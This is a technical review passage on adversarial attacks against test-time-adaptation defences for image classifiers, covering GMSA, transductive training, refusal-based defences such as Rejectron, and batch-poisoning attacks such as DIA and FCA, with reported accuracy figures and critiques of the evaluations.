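DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, comes from research on domain adaptation, which aims to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another kind without labels. Chen and colleagues turned it into a defence themselves by treating the attacked images as the new kind of data. The network has three parts:

- An encoder turns an image into features.
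- A predictor turns the features into a class.
- A discriminator guesses from the features whether the image came from the training set or the test set.

The discriminator learns to guess well. The encoder and predictor learn to minimise

classification loss on D − α × the discriminator's loss on D and U′.

Training therefore pushes the encoder towards features that reveal the class of a training image but not which set an image came from. If training succeeds, attacked test images have the same overall distribution of features as clean training images. On CIFAR-10, the weight α rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the network first learns to classify and only later to match the two sets. The defender trains a new network from scratch for every U′ and uses no adversarial training.

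Because the test images have no labels, the objective only matches the test set as a whole to the training set. It can therefore be met even when an attacked image of a dog is placed among the cats.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Transferred AutoAttack | 97.6% | 66.6% |
| Transferred PGD | 96.7% | 60.5% |
| FPA | 96.8% | 54.0% |
| GMSA-AVG | 79.4% | 5.5% |
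| GMSA-MIN | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Static adversarially trained model under AutoAttack, for comparison | 88.9% | 39.5% |

DANN looked more robust than adversarial training on both datasets under FPA, but less robust under GMSA. The best version of GMSA reduced DANN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5.5%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes.

FPA's difficulty resembles the one in the small game. When Chen and colleagues followed the attacks round by round, FPA usually didn't produce stronger batches as it went on, while GMSA-MIN did. A network trained from scratch can have different weaknesses each time, so the latest network's errors are a poor guide to the next one's. An attack that fools ten such networks is more likely to rely on a weakness they share.

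It is uncertain how much weaker FPA is than GMSA on CIFAR-10. In the earlier paper, DANN scored 54.3% under transferred PGD, 8.6% under FPA, 0.5% under GMSA-AVG and 0.1% under GMSA-MIN. The later paper describes the same network and attack settings but reports 54.0% under FPA. Clean accuracy was also different, at 92.1% in the earlier paper and 89.6% in the later one, so the trained models evidently differed. GMSA broke DANN in both papers, so that finding is more secure than any estimate of GMSA's advantage over FPA on this dataset. The MNIST results are the same in both papers.

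### When the rehearsal misleads the attacker

On MNIST, GMSA-AVG reduced DANN's accuracy to 79.37%, and GMSA-MIN reduced it to 6.2%. The attacker using GMSA-AVG had expected a much lower accuracy, because the batch he chose had reduced his own retrained model's accuracy to 10.97%. The defender trained on the same batch, but with different random numbers.

Chen and colleagues explain that the batch had failed to cover the model space. One model in the attacker's own collection still classified 71.28% of it correctly. This failure would have been visible in the minimum loss across the collection, but it was not visible in the average.

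The way GMSA picks its best round probably contributed. The attacker trained one model for each of ten batches and chose the batch with the worst accuracy. If accuracy varies between training runs, this favours a batch whose model was unusually weak by chance. Chen and colleagues repeated the defender's training on the chosen batches with five random seeds, and the results varied little, which suggests that the attacker's 10.97% was the exception.

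An evaluator can guard against this by retraining several times on the most promising batches before choosing one, and by checking that the chosen batch fools every model in the collection. The published accuracy should come from training runs that played no part in the search. Chen and colleagues did this by giving the defender separate randomness in all their experiments. Without it, they would have reported 10.97%.

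DANN's accuracy on MNIST was slightly higher under FPA (96.81%) than under transferred PGD (96.66%). FPA's first round is the transferred PGD attack, so choosing the best round should never make FPA weaker than that attack. Randomness in retraining also explains a difference this small.

### The cost and the missing guarantee

With T = 9, the attacker completes ten training runs for every batch, and the defender completes one. Against DANN, the attacker trains ten networks for 100 epochs each. Against RMC, the attacker runs ten rounds of fine-tuning per image, or 10,000 for a sequence of 1,000 images.

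GMSA also has to attack a growing number of models. In its first round it attacks one, and in its tenth it attacks ten, which adds up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If each PGD search takes 100 steps, as it did for DANN on CIFAR-10, the costs are:

| Attack | Training runs by the attacker | Gradient calculations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the static model | 0 | 100 |
| FPA | 10 | 1,000 |
| GMSA-AVG | 10 | 5,500 |
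| GMSA-MIN | 10 | 5,500 |

The two versions of GMSA differ in how many models they compute gradients on at each PGD step. GMSA-AVG computes a gradient on every model and combines them. To save memory, Chen and colleagues process the models one at a time. GMSA-MIN checks which model has the lowest loss on the image and computes a gradient on that model alone. Because each step improves the attack on only one model, GMSA-MIN needs more steps. In the tenth round it takes 1,000, while GMSA-AVG takes 100. The checks add about 38,500 passes through the models per image, although a pass takes less compute than a gradient.

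Rerunning the defender's retraining is worthwhile when the update can change the model a great deal. Against DENT, whose updates are small, it did almost no better than a good transfer attack.

Neither attack is guaranteed to converge. FPA can cycle forever, as it does in the small game. GMSA greedily chooses the best batch against the models it has so far, without planning for later rounds. PGD may miss that best batch, and the next retraining may behave unlike any earlier one. Selecting the best round limits the damage from a bad one but doesn't bring the attacker closer to the optimum. The robust accuracy measured with GMSA after ten rounds may therefore be a loose upper bound. Chen and colleagues present GMSA as a baseline and leave stronger attacks to later work.

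### Later uses

An attack's loss function can matter more than whether the attack reruns the retraining. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran ten rounds of GMSA against a defence that retrains on the test inputs and may refuse to answer. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, GMSA left 85.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Transferred AutoAttack left 75.6%, and PGD with the same cross-entropy loss, transferred from a model the attacker had trained, left 79.4%. When they changed the loss to account for refusals, GMSA was the strongest attack, leaving 73.9%.

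An evaluator who ran only the standard version of GMSA would have overstated this defence's robustness by at least 11 points, despite doing all the retraining. It makes sense to also run transfer attacks, which take little compute, and to treat any case where they beat GMSA as a sign that GMSA's loss is wrong for the defence.

Palumbo and colleagues also list RMC and DANN as baselines, but their table is not an independent replication. They copied those scores from Chen and colleagues, and several people worked on both papers.

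By 2026, attackers were applying a similar idea to lighter forms of adaptation, where the uncertainty comes from the other images in the batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* describes an attacker who has only partial knowledge of the system and builds many random simulated tasks. In each iteration, the attacker combines gradients from several batches, then takes one projected gradient step within the ℓ∞ budget. GMSA-AVG also combines gradients across several versions of the defence, but it gets those versions by retraining on its own earlier attacks. Simulating batches avoids a full training run each time, which makes the sample-wise attack practical against defences that update on every batch.

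## Fresh randomness and the option to refuse an answer

Under GMSA, RMC and DANN were less robust than ordinary adversarial training, but two other ideas kept part of their gains. The first is to train a new model using random choices the defender makes after the attack arrives, and the second is to let the defence refuse inputs it might misclassify.

### Retraining after the attack arrives

In transductive adversarial training, the defender answers each batch by training a new network from scratch. The defender uses ordinary adversarial training, but draws new random numbers for the starting weights and for the search that generates the training perturbations. The attacker knows the procedure but not these numbers, which are the defender's private randomness.

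Chen and colleagues proposed this defence and tested it with GMSA:

1. The attacker trains ten networks of his own with the same procedure, each with different random numbers.
2. He runs PGD to find perturbations that fool the ten networks jointly.
3. The defender trains an eleventh network with fresh random numbers.
4. The referee scores the eleventh network on the perturbed images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
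|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 88.5% |
| Transferred AutoAttack | 96.1% | 72.1% |
| Transferred PGD | 96.5% | 59.1% |
| FPA | 95.5% | 58.6% |
| GMSA-AVG | 94.3% | 54.1% |
| GMSA-MIN | 95.5% | 57.8% |
| Static adversarially trained model under AutoAttack, for comparison | 86.6% | 45.3% |

Under the strongest attack, the defence was still 7.7 points more robust than the static model on MNIST and 8.8 points on CIFAR-10. The 72.1% figure under transferred AutoAttack is much less informative, because many of the submitted images were probably unperturbed.

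### What the gain consists of

As Chen and colleagues describe it, the training uses only the labelled training set. It starts when a batch arrives, but the images in the batch don't seem to affect what the network learns. This would explain why FPA did hardly better than a transfer attack. FPA works by reacting to how the defence adapts, but here it could only attack ten unrelated networks in turn and keep the best result.

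A later experiment by Palumbo and colleagues supports this reading. They retrained networks for each batch, with and without an extra loss term for the test images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under GMSA was 51.6% with or without the extra term, compared with 44.8% for a static model. On MNIST, it was 93.5% without the term, 90.0% with it and 89.7% for the static model. Retraining helped again, though by less than before, and learning from the test images gave no further benefit.

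Secrecy can produce such a gain by itself. Write r for the defender's random numbers and F_r for the network they lead to. For any image,

max over δ of E[error of F_r on x + δ] ≤ E[max over δ of error of F_r on x + δ],

where E averages over r. On the left, the attacker has to choose one perturbation for all the networks the defender might train. On the right, he sees the network first, as he would with a static model. Secret retraining therefore can't lower true robust accuracy below the average for static models trained in the same way. How much it helps depends on how far the networks' weaknesses differ.

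Suppose an attacker has three possible perturbations for an image. They fool 30%, 45% and 60% of the networks that training could produce, and every network is fooled by at least one. If the attacker can see the network, he can always choose a perturbation that works. Otherwise his best choice is the third, which fails 40% of the time however much computing power he has.

But he first has to find out that the third perturbation is the best. If he has trained only one network, all three might fool it. With ten networks, his estimate of each success rate is typically off by about 15 percentage points, so he could easily confuse 45% with 60%. With a hundred, the error falls to about 5 points.

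The remaining gain on CIFAR-10 could therefore be partly real and partly a result of the attacker's small ensemble. Increasing the ensemble from one network to ten lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 54.1%, and a larger ensemble might lower it further. The attack also used cross-entropy instead of the high-confidence losses that worked well against DENT.

If training ignores the test images, the attacker could use a larger ensemble, because he can train his networks once and reuse them against every batch. The defender has to train a new network for each batch. By the eleventh batch, the defender has trained more networks than an attacker who uses ten. With DANN, by contrast, the attacker needed ten training runs for every batch.

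The defender needs a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained for 110 epochs, with half of the training examples adversarial and ten PGD steps for each of those. That takes about 33 million gradient calculations per batch, or 3,300 per image if the batch contains 10,000 images. A defender could avoid the delay by training a stock of secret networks in advance and using each for one batch, which would give the same protection in a one-round game.

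The 54.1% is also the score for a single attempt, and would probably be lower if an attacker could resubmit an image and face a new network each time.

### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes the perturbation budget and lets the attacker send any inputs. No ordinary classifier can be safe here, because the attacker only has to find one mistake and send many copies of it. The defence therefore needs to be able to refuse inputs and to see the unlabelled test inputs together, since a single copy may look normal.

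The defender first trains a classifier h. The attacker, who knows the training data, the algorithm and h, chooses the test inputs. The defender then decides which inputs to answer. He errs if he misclassifies an input he answers, or if he refuses a clean input from the same source as the training data. The guarantee doesn't limit refusals of the attacker's inputs, because refusing them may be the right decision.

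The version of the algorithm that uses training labels, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Accept every input.
2. Look for another classifier c, of the same type as h, that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the accepted test inputs.
3. If there is one, refuse all inputs on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

For example, suppose the correct rule is that numbers inside some unknown interval are positive. The positive training examples run from 4.0 to 6.0, and the nearest negative ones are 3.8 and 6.2. The defender chooses the interval from 4.0 to 6.0. The attacker sends 500 copies of 3.9, which this interval labels negative. An interval from 3.9 to 6.0 fits the training data equally well but labels all 500 copies positive, so the algorithm refuses everything from 3.9 up to 4.0. It refuses few clean inputs, because no training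 example fell in that gap.

The same reasoning works whenever the correct rule is among the classifiers that the algorithm can search. If h were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the correct rule would qualify as c and the algorithm would not have stopped. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) also explains why the algorithm is unlikely to refuse many clean test inputs. The algorithm never refuses a training example, because c and h agree on all of them, and clean test inputs come from the same source.

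This last step requires the type of classifier to have a limited VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. For intervals d is 2, because no interval can include two points and leave out one between them. With n training examples and n test inputs, both errors are at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, the bound is about 1%. The usual bound when test and training data come from the same source is d/n, or 0.01% here, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable when the sources can differ.

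URejectron, the version without labels, looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. Its simplest form trains one discriminator to tell training inputs from test inputs, and refuses to classify any input that the discriminator clearly identifies as a test input.

### URejectron with deep networks

Chen and colleagues tried this simple form on photographs of German traffic signs. The classifier was a deep network with 99.6% accuracy on held-out images. Half of each test set was normal images and half was attacked images. They computed the attacks on the classifier without using knowledge of URejectron.

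URejectron worked against PGD, which had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 3.7%. But when Chen and colleagues switched to the Carlini-Wagner attack, the discriminator accepted attacked images that the classifier got wrong. This attack looks for a small ℓ₂ change and, with the settings they used, its objective doesn't push images further once they cross the decision boundary, so it probably left fewer traces for the discriminator to detect.

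URejectron also refused harmless images. When Chen and colleagues slightly brightened the normal images, it refused all of them, even though the classifier still labelled 98.9% correctly.

Neither result contradicts the theorem. The brighter images no longer came from the same source as the training data, so the defence can refuse them without violating the guarantee. The theorem also gives no useful limit on accepted mistakes here, because a deep network's VC dimension is far too large for the 63,000 training images. A single discriminator is also a simplification of the full algorithm.

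### Why the attack must also win acceptance

Refusals require a different definition of robust accuracy. Palumbo and colleagues count an error if the defence accepts and misclassifies an input, or if it refuses an input that the attacker left unchanged. Refusing a perturbed input counts as a success. A defence that refuses everything scores zero, because the attacker can submit the clean images.

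This changes what the attacker should look for. Suppose the defence refuses any image within 2 pixel levels of the classifier's decision boundary, and the attacker has a budget of 8 levels. The table shows three images at different distances from the boundary.

| Clean image's distance from the boundary | Left unchanged | Pushed 1 level past the boundary | Pushed the full 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
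| 1 level | Refused, an error | Refused, no error | Accepted and wrong, an error |
| 5 levels | Correct | Refused, no error | Accepted and wrong, an error |
| 7 levels | Correct | Refused, no error | Refused, no error |

When the defence can refuse to answer, an attack that stops just past the decision boundary never succeeds, although it always fools the underlying classifier. The attacker has to move the image far enough into the wrong class for the defence to accept it. If the region of the wrong class is too narrow for that, the attacker's only chance may be to leave the image unchanged.

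Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a second term to the usual loss:

L_REJ(z, y) = L_CE(z, y) + λ′‖z − p(z)‖.

L_CE is cross-entropy and z is the perturbed image. A short PGD search finds p(z), the point within the refusal distance of z where the two most likely classes are closest in probability. This point lies on the boundary, close to z, if the boundary is near, and tends to lie at the edge of the search area if the boundary is out of reach. Increasing the distance between z and p(z) therefore moves the image away from the boundary. The attack switches the distance term off while the classifier is still correct, because the term would otherwise keep the image from crossing the boundary.

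On a static CIFAR-10 model that could refuse to answer, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 52.4% with the cross-entropy loss and to 45.8% with the L_REJ loss. AutoAttack, which does not account for refusals, reduced it to 59.2%.

Rejection-aware GMSA follows the usual GMSA rounds, but the attacker adds the refusal rule to each retrained model and runs PGD on L_REJ. For each image, the attacker counts how many of these models accept and misclassify the perturbed version, and how many refuse or misclassify the clean one. The version with the higher count goes into the next batch.

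The same group attacked URejectron with a loss that rewards both a wrong label and a low chance of refusal. On CIFAR-10, URejectron's robust accuracy was 14.5% even at its best refusal threshold, which turned refusals off completely. At low thresholds it refused nearly everything and scored close to zero.

### Combining retraining with refusal

Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 that refusal can double the size of the perturbation a classifier withstands. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every image within 4 levels of a clean image, and the defence refuses an input if any image within 4 levels of it gets a different label. If an attacker moves the clean image by 8 levels, the midpoint between the clean and attacked images is 4 levels from each, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the defence accepts the attacked image, that image must have the same label as the midpoint, so its label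 is also correct.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, apply this idea to a defender who has seen the test inputs. If the attacker uses a full budget of 9 levels, the point a third of the way from the clean image to the attacked one is 3 levels from the clean image and 6 from the attacked one. Assume the model's label is constant within 3 levels of that point. If the defence refuses inputs within 3 levels of the decision boundary, the label is also constant within 3 levels of any attacked image it accepts. These two zones meet, so any accepted answer matches the label at the intermediate point. With enough training data, that label is usually correct. The theorem requires only that some available classifier withstands attacks of two-thirds the budget, whereas the corresponding result for retraining without refusal requires one that withstands attacks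 of twice the budget.

But the defender doesn't know where the intermediate point is. To be safe, he needs a model whose label is constant across the full budget around each attacked image, and there may not be one. The 2024 paper's guarantee that the method finds a suitable model holds only under the stronger condition, where a classifier withstands twice the budget.

The practical defence follows the theory loosely. The defender adversarially trains a new network with fresh randomness and adds a loss term that penalises changes in its predictions within the budget around each test input. The defender then uses PGD to search around each input, and refuses to label the input if a change of a quarter of the budget alters the prediction.

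| Defence, under the strongest attack tested in 2023 | CIFAR-10 | Inputs refused | MNIST | Inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static adversarial training | 44.8% | – | 89.7% | – |
| Static adversarial training with refusal | 63.4% | 38.4% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
| Transductive adversarial training | 54.1% | – | 94.3% | – |
| URejectron | 14.5% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 27.4% |
| Retraining with refusal | 73.9% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 12.6% |

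The 73.9% can include refusals as well as correct answers. The defence refused 20.8% of inputs, so it may have answered as few as 53.1% correctly, about the same as transductive adversarial training. Most of the improvement seems to come from replacing wrong answers with refusals. When Palumbo and colleagues removed the loss term for the test images but kept the refusals, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 73.9% to 72.5%. Without refusals, it was 51.6%.

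The size of the benefit from retraining is less clear. The paper reports 63.4% for static training with refusal, but elsewhere it reports 45.8% for a model it describes in the same way, under the same loss. Retraining could therefore add about 10 points over a static model with refusal, or about 28.

The scoring rule can also make a defence look more useful than it is. On MNIST, the combined defence kept most of its robust accuracy when the budget rose to 0.6, enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. The high score must therefore come from refusals or from an attack that failed to find the grey square. The rule also counts refusing a slightly brightened image as a success, so it would not reveal URejectron's problem with harmless changes.

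The 2024 paper reports higher robust accuracy, 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, both with a budget of 8/255. It compares these with 71.1% and 42.7% for the best static models, but those models had to answer every input. A static defence that can refuse is more fairly compared with a static classifier's robust accuracy at half the budget. Palumbo and colleagues used this comparison in 2023 as a plausibility check and put the limit for CIFAR-10 at 79%. The 81.6% result is above that limit, but the limit should have risen as static classifiers improved, and it doesn't strictly apply to a defence that retrains.

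Retraining with refusal is too slow for a service that has to answer immediately, as its designers acknowledge. Attacking it also takes a lot of computation.

Chen and all four co-authors also worked on both versions of *Two Heads*, so the same group designed these defences and the attacks used to test them. GMSA did much better against the combined defence after the group changed GMSA's loss. Improving the loss further or using a larger collection of models might lower robust accuracy again.

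## Attacks on the stream and on other people's inputs

A static model classifies each image independently, so an attacker can only cause errors on the images he changes. If the model adapts on a batch or a stream, he can also use test-time poisoning to cause errors on images he never touches. An evaluator has to measure these errors separately, because a defence could classify every attacked image correctly and still misclassify unchanged images in the same batch or stream.

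### How one value flips its neighbour

Suppose a model computes one number per image, subtracts the batch mean, and predicts class A if the result is positive and class B otherwise. A batch contains five images with values 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10, so the mean is 5. An attacker who controls the last image raises its value from 10 to 25, which raises the mean to 8.

| Image | Value minus mean, before | Value minus mean, after | Value minus median, before and after |
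|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | −4 | −7 | −3 |
| Value 3 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Value 4 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Value 7 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Attacker's, 10 then 25 | +5 | +17 | +6, then +21 |

The image with value 7 is the same as before, but its prediction has changed from A to B. Batch normalisation also divides by the standard deviation, but this is positive, so dividing by it can't reverse a sign.

In a batch of n images, changing one image's value shifts the mean by only 1/n of that change. To raise the mean by 3 in a batch of 200, an attacker must raise one image's value by 600, or 40 images' values by 15 each. This is why poisoning attacks usually need several malicious images. A deep network makes the attack easier, because a shift in one normalisation layer changes the inputs to all later layers.

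Malicious images can also do damage through the gradient step on the shared parameters. This damage lasts until the defence resets the parameters, whereas damage through the normalisation statistics ends with the batch, because the model recomputes those statistics for every batch.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

The Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, mainly exploits the batch statistics. The attacker controls a few images in the batch and can make them anything with valid pixel values. He can also read the other images and the model's current weights, as a malicious insider might. In the main version, he picks one benign image x* and a wrong label t, then solves

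minimise L(f(x*; θ′(B)), t) over the malicious images.

B is the whole batch, and θ′(B) stands for the model's parameters and statistics after it has adapted to B. This is a bilevel problem, as in the attacks on retraining, and the search works as follows:

1. Combine the malicious images with the benign ones.
2. Recompute the normalisation statistics on the whole batch.
3. Optionally, take the defence's gradient step on the parameters.
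4. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the malicious pixels.
5. Adjust those pixels, clip them to valid values, and repeat.

Wu and colleagues skipped step 3 in most experiments, reasoning that these methods make only one small update per batch and so barely change the parameters. Without step 3, the attacker doesn't need to compute second derivatives or know which adaptation method the victim uses. Wu and colleagues report that this shortcut worked about as well as the full calculation, and sometimes better.

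The DIA tests used corrupted images in batches of 200. The table shows how often the model gave the target image the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The first method only re-estimates the statistics, while the pseudo-label methods also train the model on its own predictions.

| Dataset and malicious share | Statistics only | Tent | Hard pseudo-labels | Conjugate pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
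| CIFAR-10-C, 5% | 25.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 20% | 92.8% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 10% | 93.7% | 72.8% | 87.3% | 71.6% |
| ImageNet-C, 2.5% | 80.8% | 75.7% | 69.9% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-C, 5% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 92.8% |

DIA works best against the statistics-only method, for which leaving out the gradient step does not weaken the attack. Each success in this table affects a single image. An indiscriminate version of the attack tries to raise the error rate on all benign images. Against Tent, it raised that rate from 10.5% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious images, and from 45.5% to 75.0% on ImageNet-C with 10%.

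A stealthier version of the attack also rewards correct predictions on the other benign images. On CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious images, this limited the loss of accuracy on the other benign images to about 2%, while the targeted attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time. The malicious images can also look ordinary. With perturbations limited to 8/255, 32 malicious images were enough for a success rate near 100% on ImageNet-C, compared with 16 when perturbations were unlimited.

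Wu and colleagues also tried to protect the statistics. Their simplest idea was to mix the batch mean with the mean from training:

μ = τ·μ_train + (1 − τ)·μ_batch.

If the training mean in the five-image example is 5 and τ is 0.6, the attack raises the mean to 6.2 instead of 8, and the image with value 7 keeps its label. On ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images, combining τ = 0.6 with an adversarially trained base model reduced the attack's success rate to about 20%. Accuracy on corrupted images began to fall only at higher values of τ.

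An adversarially trained base model gave less protection without this mixing. It reduced the attack's success by about 80% when the attacker used 8 malicious images, but attacks with 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues ran most of these tests on the statistics-only method. Their attack does not account for the gradient step, so a method that uses this step could have looked better protected than it was.

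The most direct remedy is to adapt on each image alone, which removes the influence of other images. But Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse than those that use a batch.

### Poisoning without seeing other people's inputs

An outside attacker would rarely have the access DIA assumes. Cong, He and colleagues designed another early attack, TePA, which doesn't need the victim's current weights or other users' images. According to *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, the attacker trains a surrogate, possibly with a different architecture, on the same training data as the victim's model. The attacker then perturbs images to increase the surrogate's entropy and sends them all to the victim before any benign images arrive.

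Images that the model is uncertain about are useful to an attacker because they produce large updates in Tent. In the two-class example of Tent's update, an image's pull on the shift β was proportional to s·p(1 − p), where s is the score and p is the probability of class A. The pull is largest when the model gives its preferred class a probability of about 0.82, and it almost disappears when the model is very confident. It is zero at 0.5, so perfectly balanced predictions don't help the attacker.

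*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* objects to the access that DIA needs and to the timing of TePA. Its own attacker starts with only the model's architecture and initial weights. He submits images while the service is running and sees the predictions only for those images. His attack has these parts:

- **A surrogate that follows the victim.** After each submission, the attacker trains his copy to give the same probabilities as the service.
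- **Matched features.** A penalty keeps the mean and covariance of the malicious images' internal features close to those of clean images, because the damage otherwise transfers poorly to other users' images.
- **A choice of loss.** The high-entropy loss spreads the probability evenly over all the wrong classes. The low-entropy loss makes the model confident in a wrong class and gives each true class a different wrong one, since some defences reduce the weight of overrepresented classes.

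The next table gives the error on untouched CIFAR-10-C images at the highest corruption severity, with poisoned batches spread evenly through the stream. EATA and SAR minimise entropy and guard against unreliable or destabilising images. CoTTA and ROID keep a slow-moving average of the model's weights. The DIA and TePA attacks were adapted to the study's rules, so their scores are not for the original versions.

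| Attack | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 18.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| DIA, adapted | 26.0% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| TePA, adapted | 33.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% | 16.6% | 18.8% |
| Low-entropy | 54.1% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| High-entropy | 73.9% | 29.7% | 24.6% | 17.5% | 17.0% |

The adapted DIA raised Tent's error by 6.3 points, compared with 16.5 points for the original indiscriminate attack. The original test used milder corruption, so not all of this difference comes from the attacker's reduced access. The adapted DIA added only 1.8 points on average across the seven adaptation methods in the study.

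The study concludes that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed. Its results support this for CoTTA and ROID on CIFAR-10-C, but not for Tent. Without adaptation, the base model had an error of 43.8%, which poisoning cannot change. Both new losses pushed Tent's error above this level, so adapting with Tent under attack was worse than not adapting at all.

CoTTA's resistance also depended on the data. On ImageNet-C, an ordinary attack that maximises cross-entropy raised CoTTA's error on untouched images from 62.5% to 72.4% when the poisoned batches were concentrated in a short period.

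Hiding the updated weights gave little protection. Against Tent, the low-entropy attack caused an error of 56.8% when the attacker used the live weights and 54.1% when the attacker used a surrogate updated to follow the victim model. It caused only 38.1% when the attacker used the initial weights throughout.

The study also added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time:

| Defence | Error, low-entropy attack | Error, high-entropy attack |
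|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Plus a filter for uncertain images | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Plus data augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Plus weight averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |

The filter mostly stopped the attack that relied on uncertainty. Adding augmentation and weight averaging brought the error almost back to its unattacked level. But both attacks predate these combinations, and an attacker who knew about the augmentation could prepare images that still work after it is applied. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to networks of devices that adapt separately and merge their updates on a server.

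### Poisoning without the true labels

DIA's indiscriminate version needs the correct label of every benign image, because it tries to make the model disagree with those labels. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that even an insider wouldn't have these labels. When they used the model's own predictions instead, DIA became almost harmless on CIFAR-10-C.

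Their Feature Collapse Attack (FCA) instead works on the network's last-layer features. It perturbs the malicious images so that the benign images' features

- move away from the average for their predicted class,
- move towards the average of the whole batch, and
- change as much as possible when the model adapts.

This makes the classes harder to separate. The third effect was the most important, since using it alone raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 33.1%. The table shows how the full attack affects untouched images when 40 of the 200 images in a batch are malicious and the budget is 8/255.

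| Attack on Tent | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 49.4% | 42.3% |
| DIA with true labels | 33.6% | 62.6% | 50.7% |
| DIA with predicted labels | 20.7% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| FCA, no labels | 38.0% | 62.2% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10-C, FCA did more damage than DIA even though DIA had the true labels. FCA still raised Tent's error to 24.8% with 10 malicious images instead of 40. When the attacker had only the initial weights, 40 malicious images raised the error to 36.0%.

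FCA's attacker needs the other users' images, because the loss is a sum over the benign images in the batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* lists FCA as an attack without access to user data, which doesn't fit this loss.

This access may explain why FCA worked about equally well against all five methods that Rifat and colleagues tested, including EATA and SAR. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised their error to between 37.3% and 40.2%. All five re-estimate the normalisation statistics, and an attacker who sees the whole batch can design his images for that batch. An attacker who can't see it depends more on corrupting the parameters, and the methods differ much more in how they update those. Corrupting the parameters also takes time, and TePA's loss raised Tent's error only to 20.8% when Rifat and colleagues gave it a single batch.

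### Replacing the mean with a median

MedBN (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean in the normalisation layers with a median to protect against extreme values. In the five-image example, the median is 4 both before and after the attack, so the image with value 7 keeps its label.

A group of malicious images can still move a median. If 40 of 200 images have values above all the others, the batch median is roughly the 100th-lowest of the 160 benign values. For a normally distributed feature, that is about 0.32 standard deviations above the benign median. With 10 malicious images, the shift is only 0.07. The median therefore limits the damage in each channel, but an attacker who controls a fifth of the batch can still shift many channels at once.

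MedBN also makes gradient attacks difficult for a reason unrelated to robustness. A small change to an image affects the median only if that image supplies the middle value, so the median's gradient is zero for nearly every image. An attacker who differentiates through MedBN gets almost no guidance and may conclude that the defence works.

Transfer attacks avoid this problem. Rifat and colleagues computed FCA's perturbations on a model with ordinary batch normalisation, submitted them to models with MedBN, and found the defence largely ineffective. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, perturbations from an ordinary model also succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. The images had been designed to shift a mean, but they also shifted the median enough to cause errors.

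Rifat and colleagues also tested the mixture of training and batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, giving the training statistics a weight of 0.8 reduced Tent's error under FCA from 38.0% to 33.6%, still far above the 19.7% error without an attack. Filtering out uncertain images didn't help because the malicious images had about the same entropy as the benign ones.

### Attacks on marked inputs

An operator without labels can't measure accuracy but can notice if the model suddenly predicts one class far more often. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (May 2026) describes an attack meant to avoid this kind of detection. The attacker wants the model to misclassify images that carry a certain mark, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern, and to classify all others normally. The mark could be a sticker on an object that someone else photographs, so the attacker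 doesn't need to see the victim's image.

The attacker prepares the attack on the initial model with his own images. In each simulated batch, he marks some images to stand in for the victims' inputs, perturbs others, and leaves the rest unchanged. One loss pushes the predictions for the marked images towards the target class, and a second penalises changes in the predictions for the unmarked ones.

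The gradients of these two losses pointed in opposing directions in 99.9% of the steps, and adding the losses together reduced the attack's average success on CIFAR-10-C from 87.4% to 37.7%. The paper's attack therefore keeps each step close to the gradient of the attack loss and uses the second loss only to adjust it, which raised success to 91.0%.

The table shows how often Tent assigned images with the wave pattern to the target class. The attacker had a budget of 16/255, and 5% of the images carried the pattern.

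| Attack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, mark only | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2025 surrogate attack, adapted | 25.4% | 30.2% | 49.5% |
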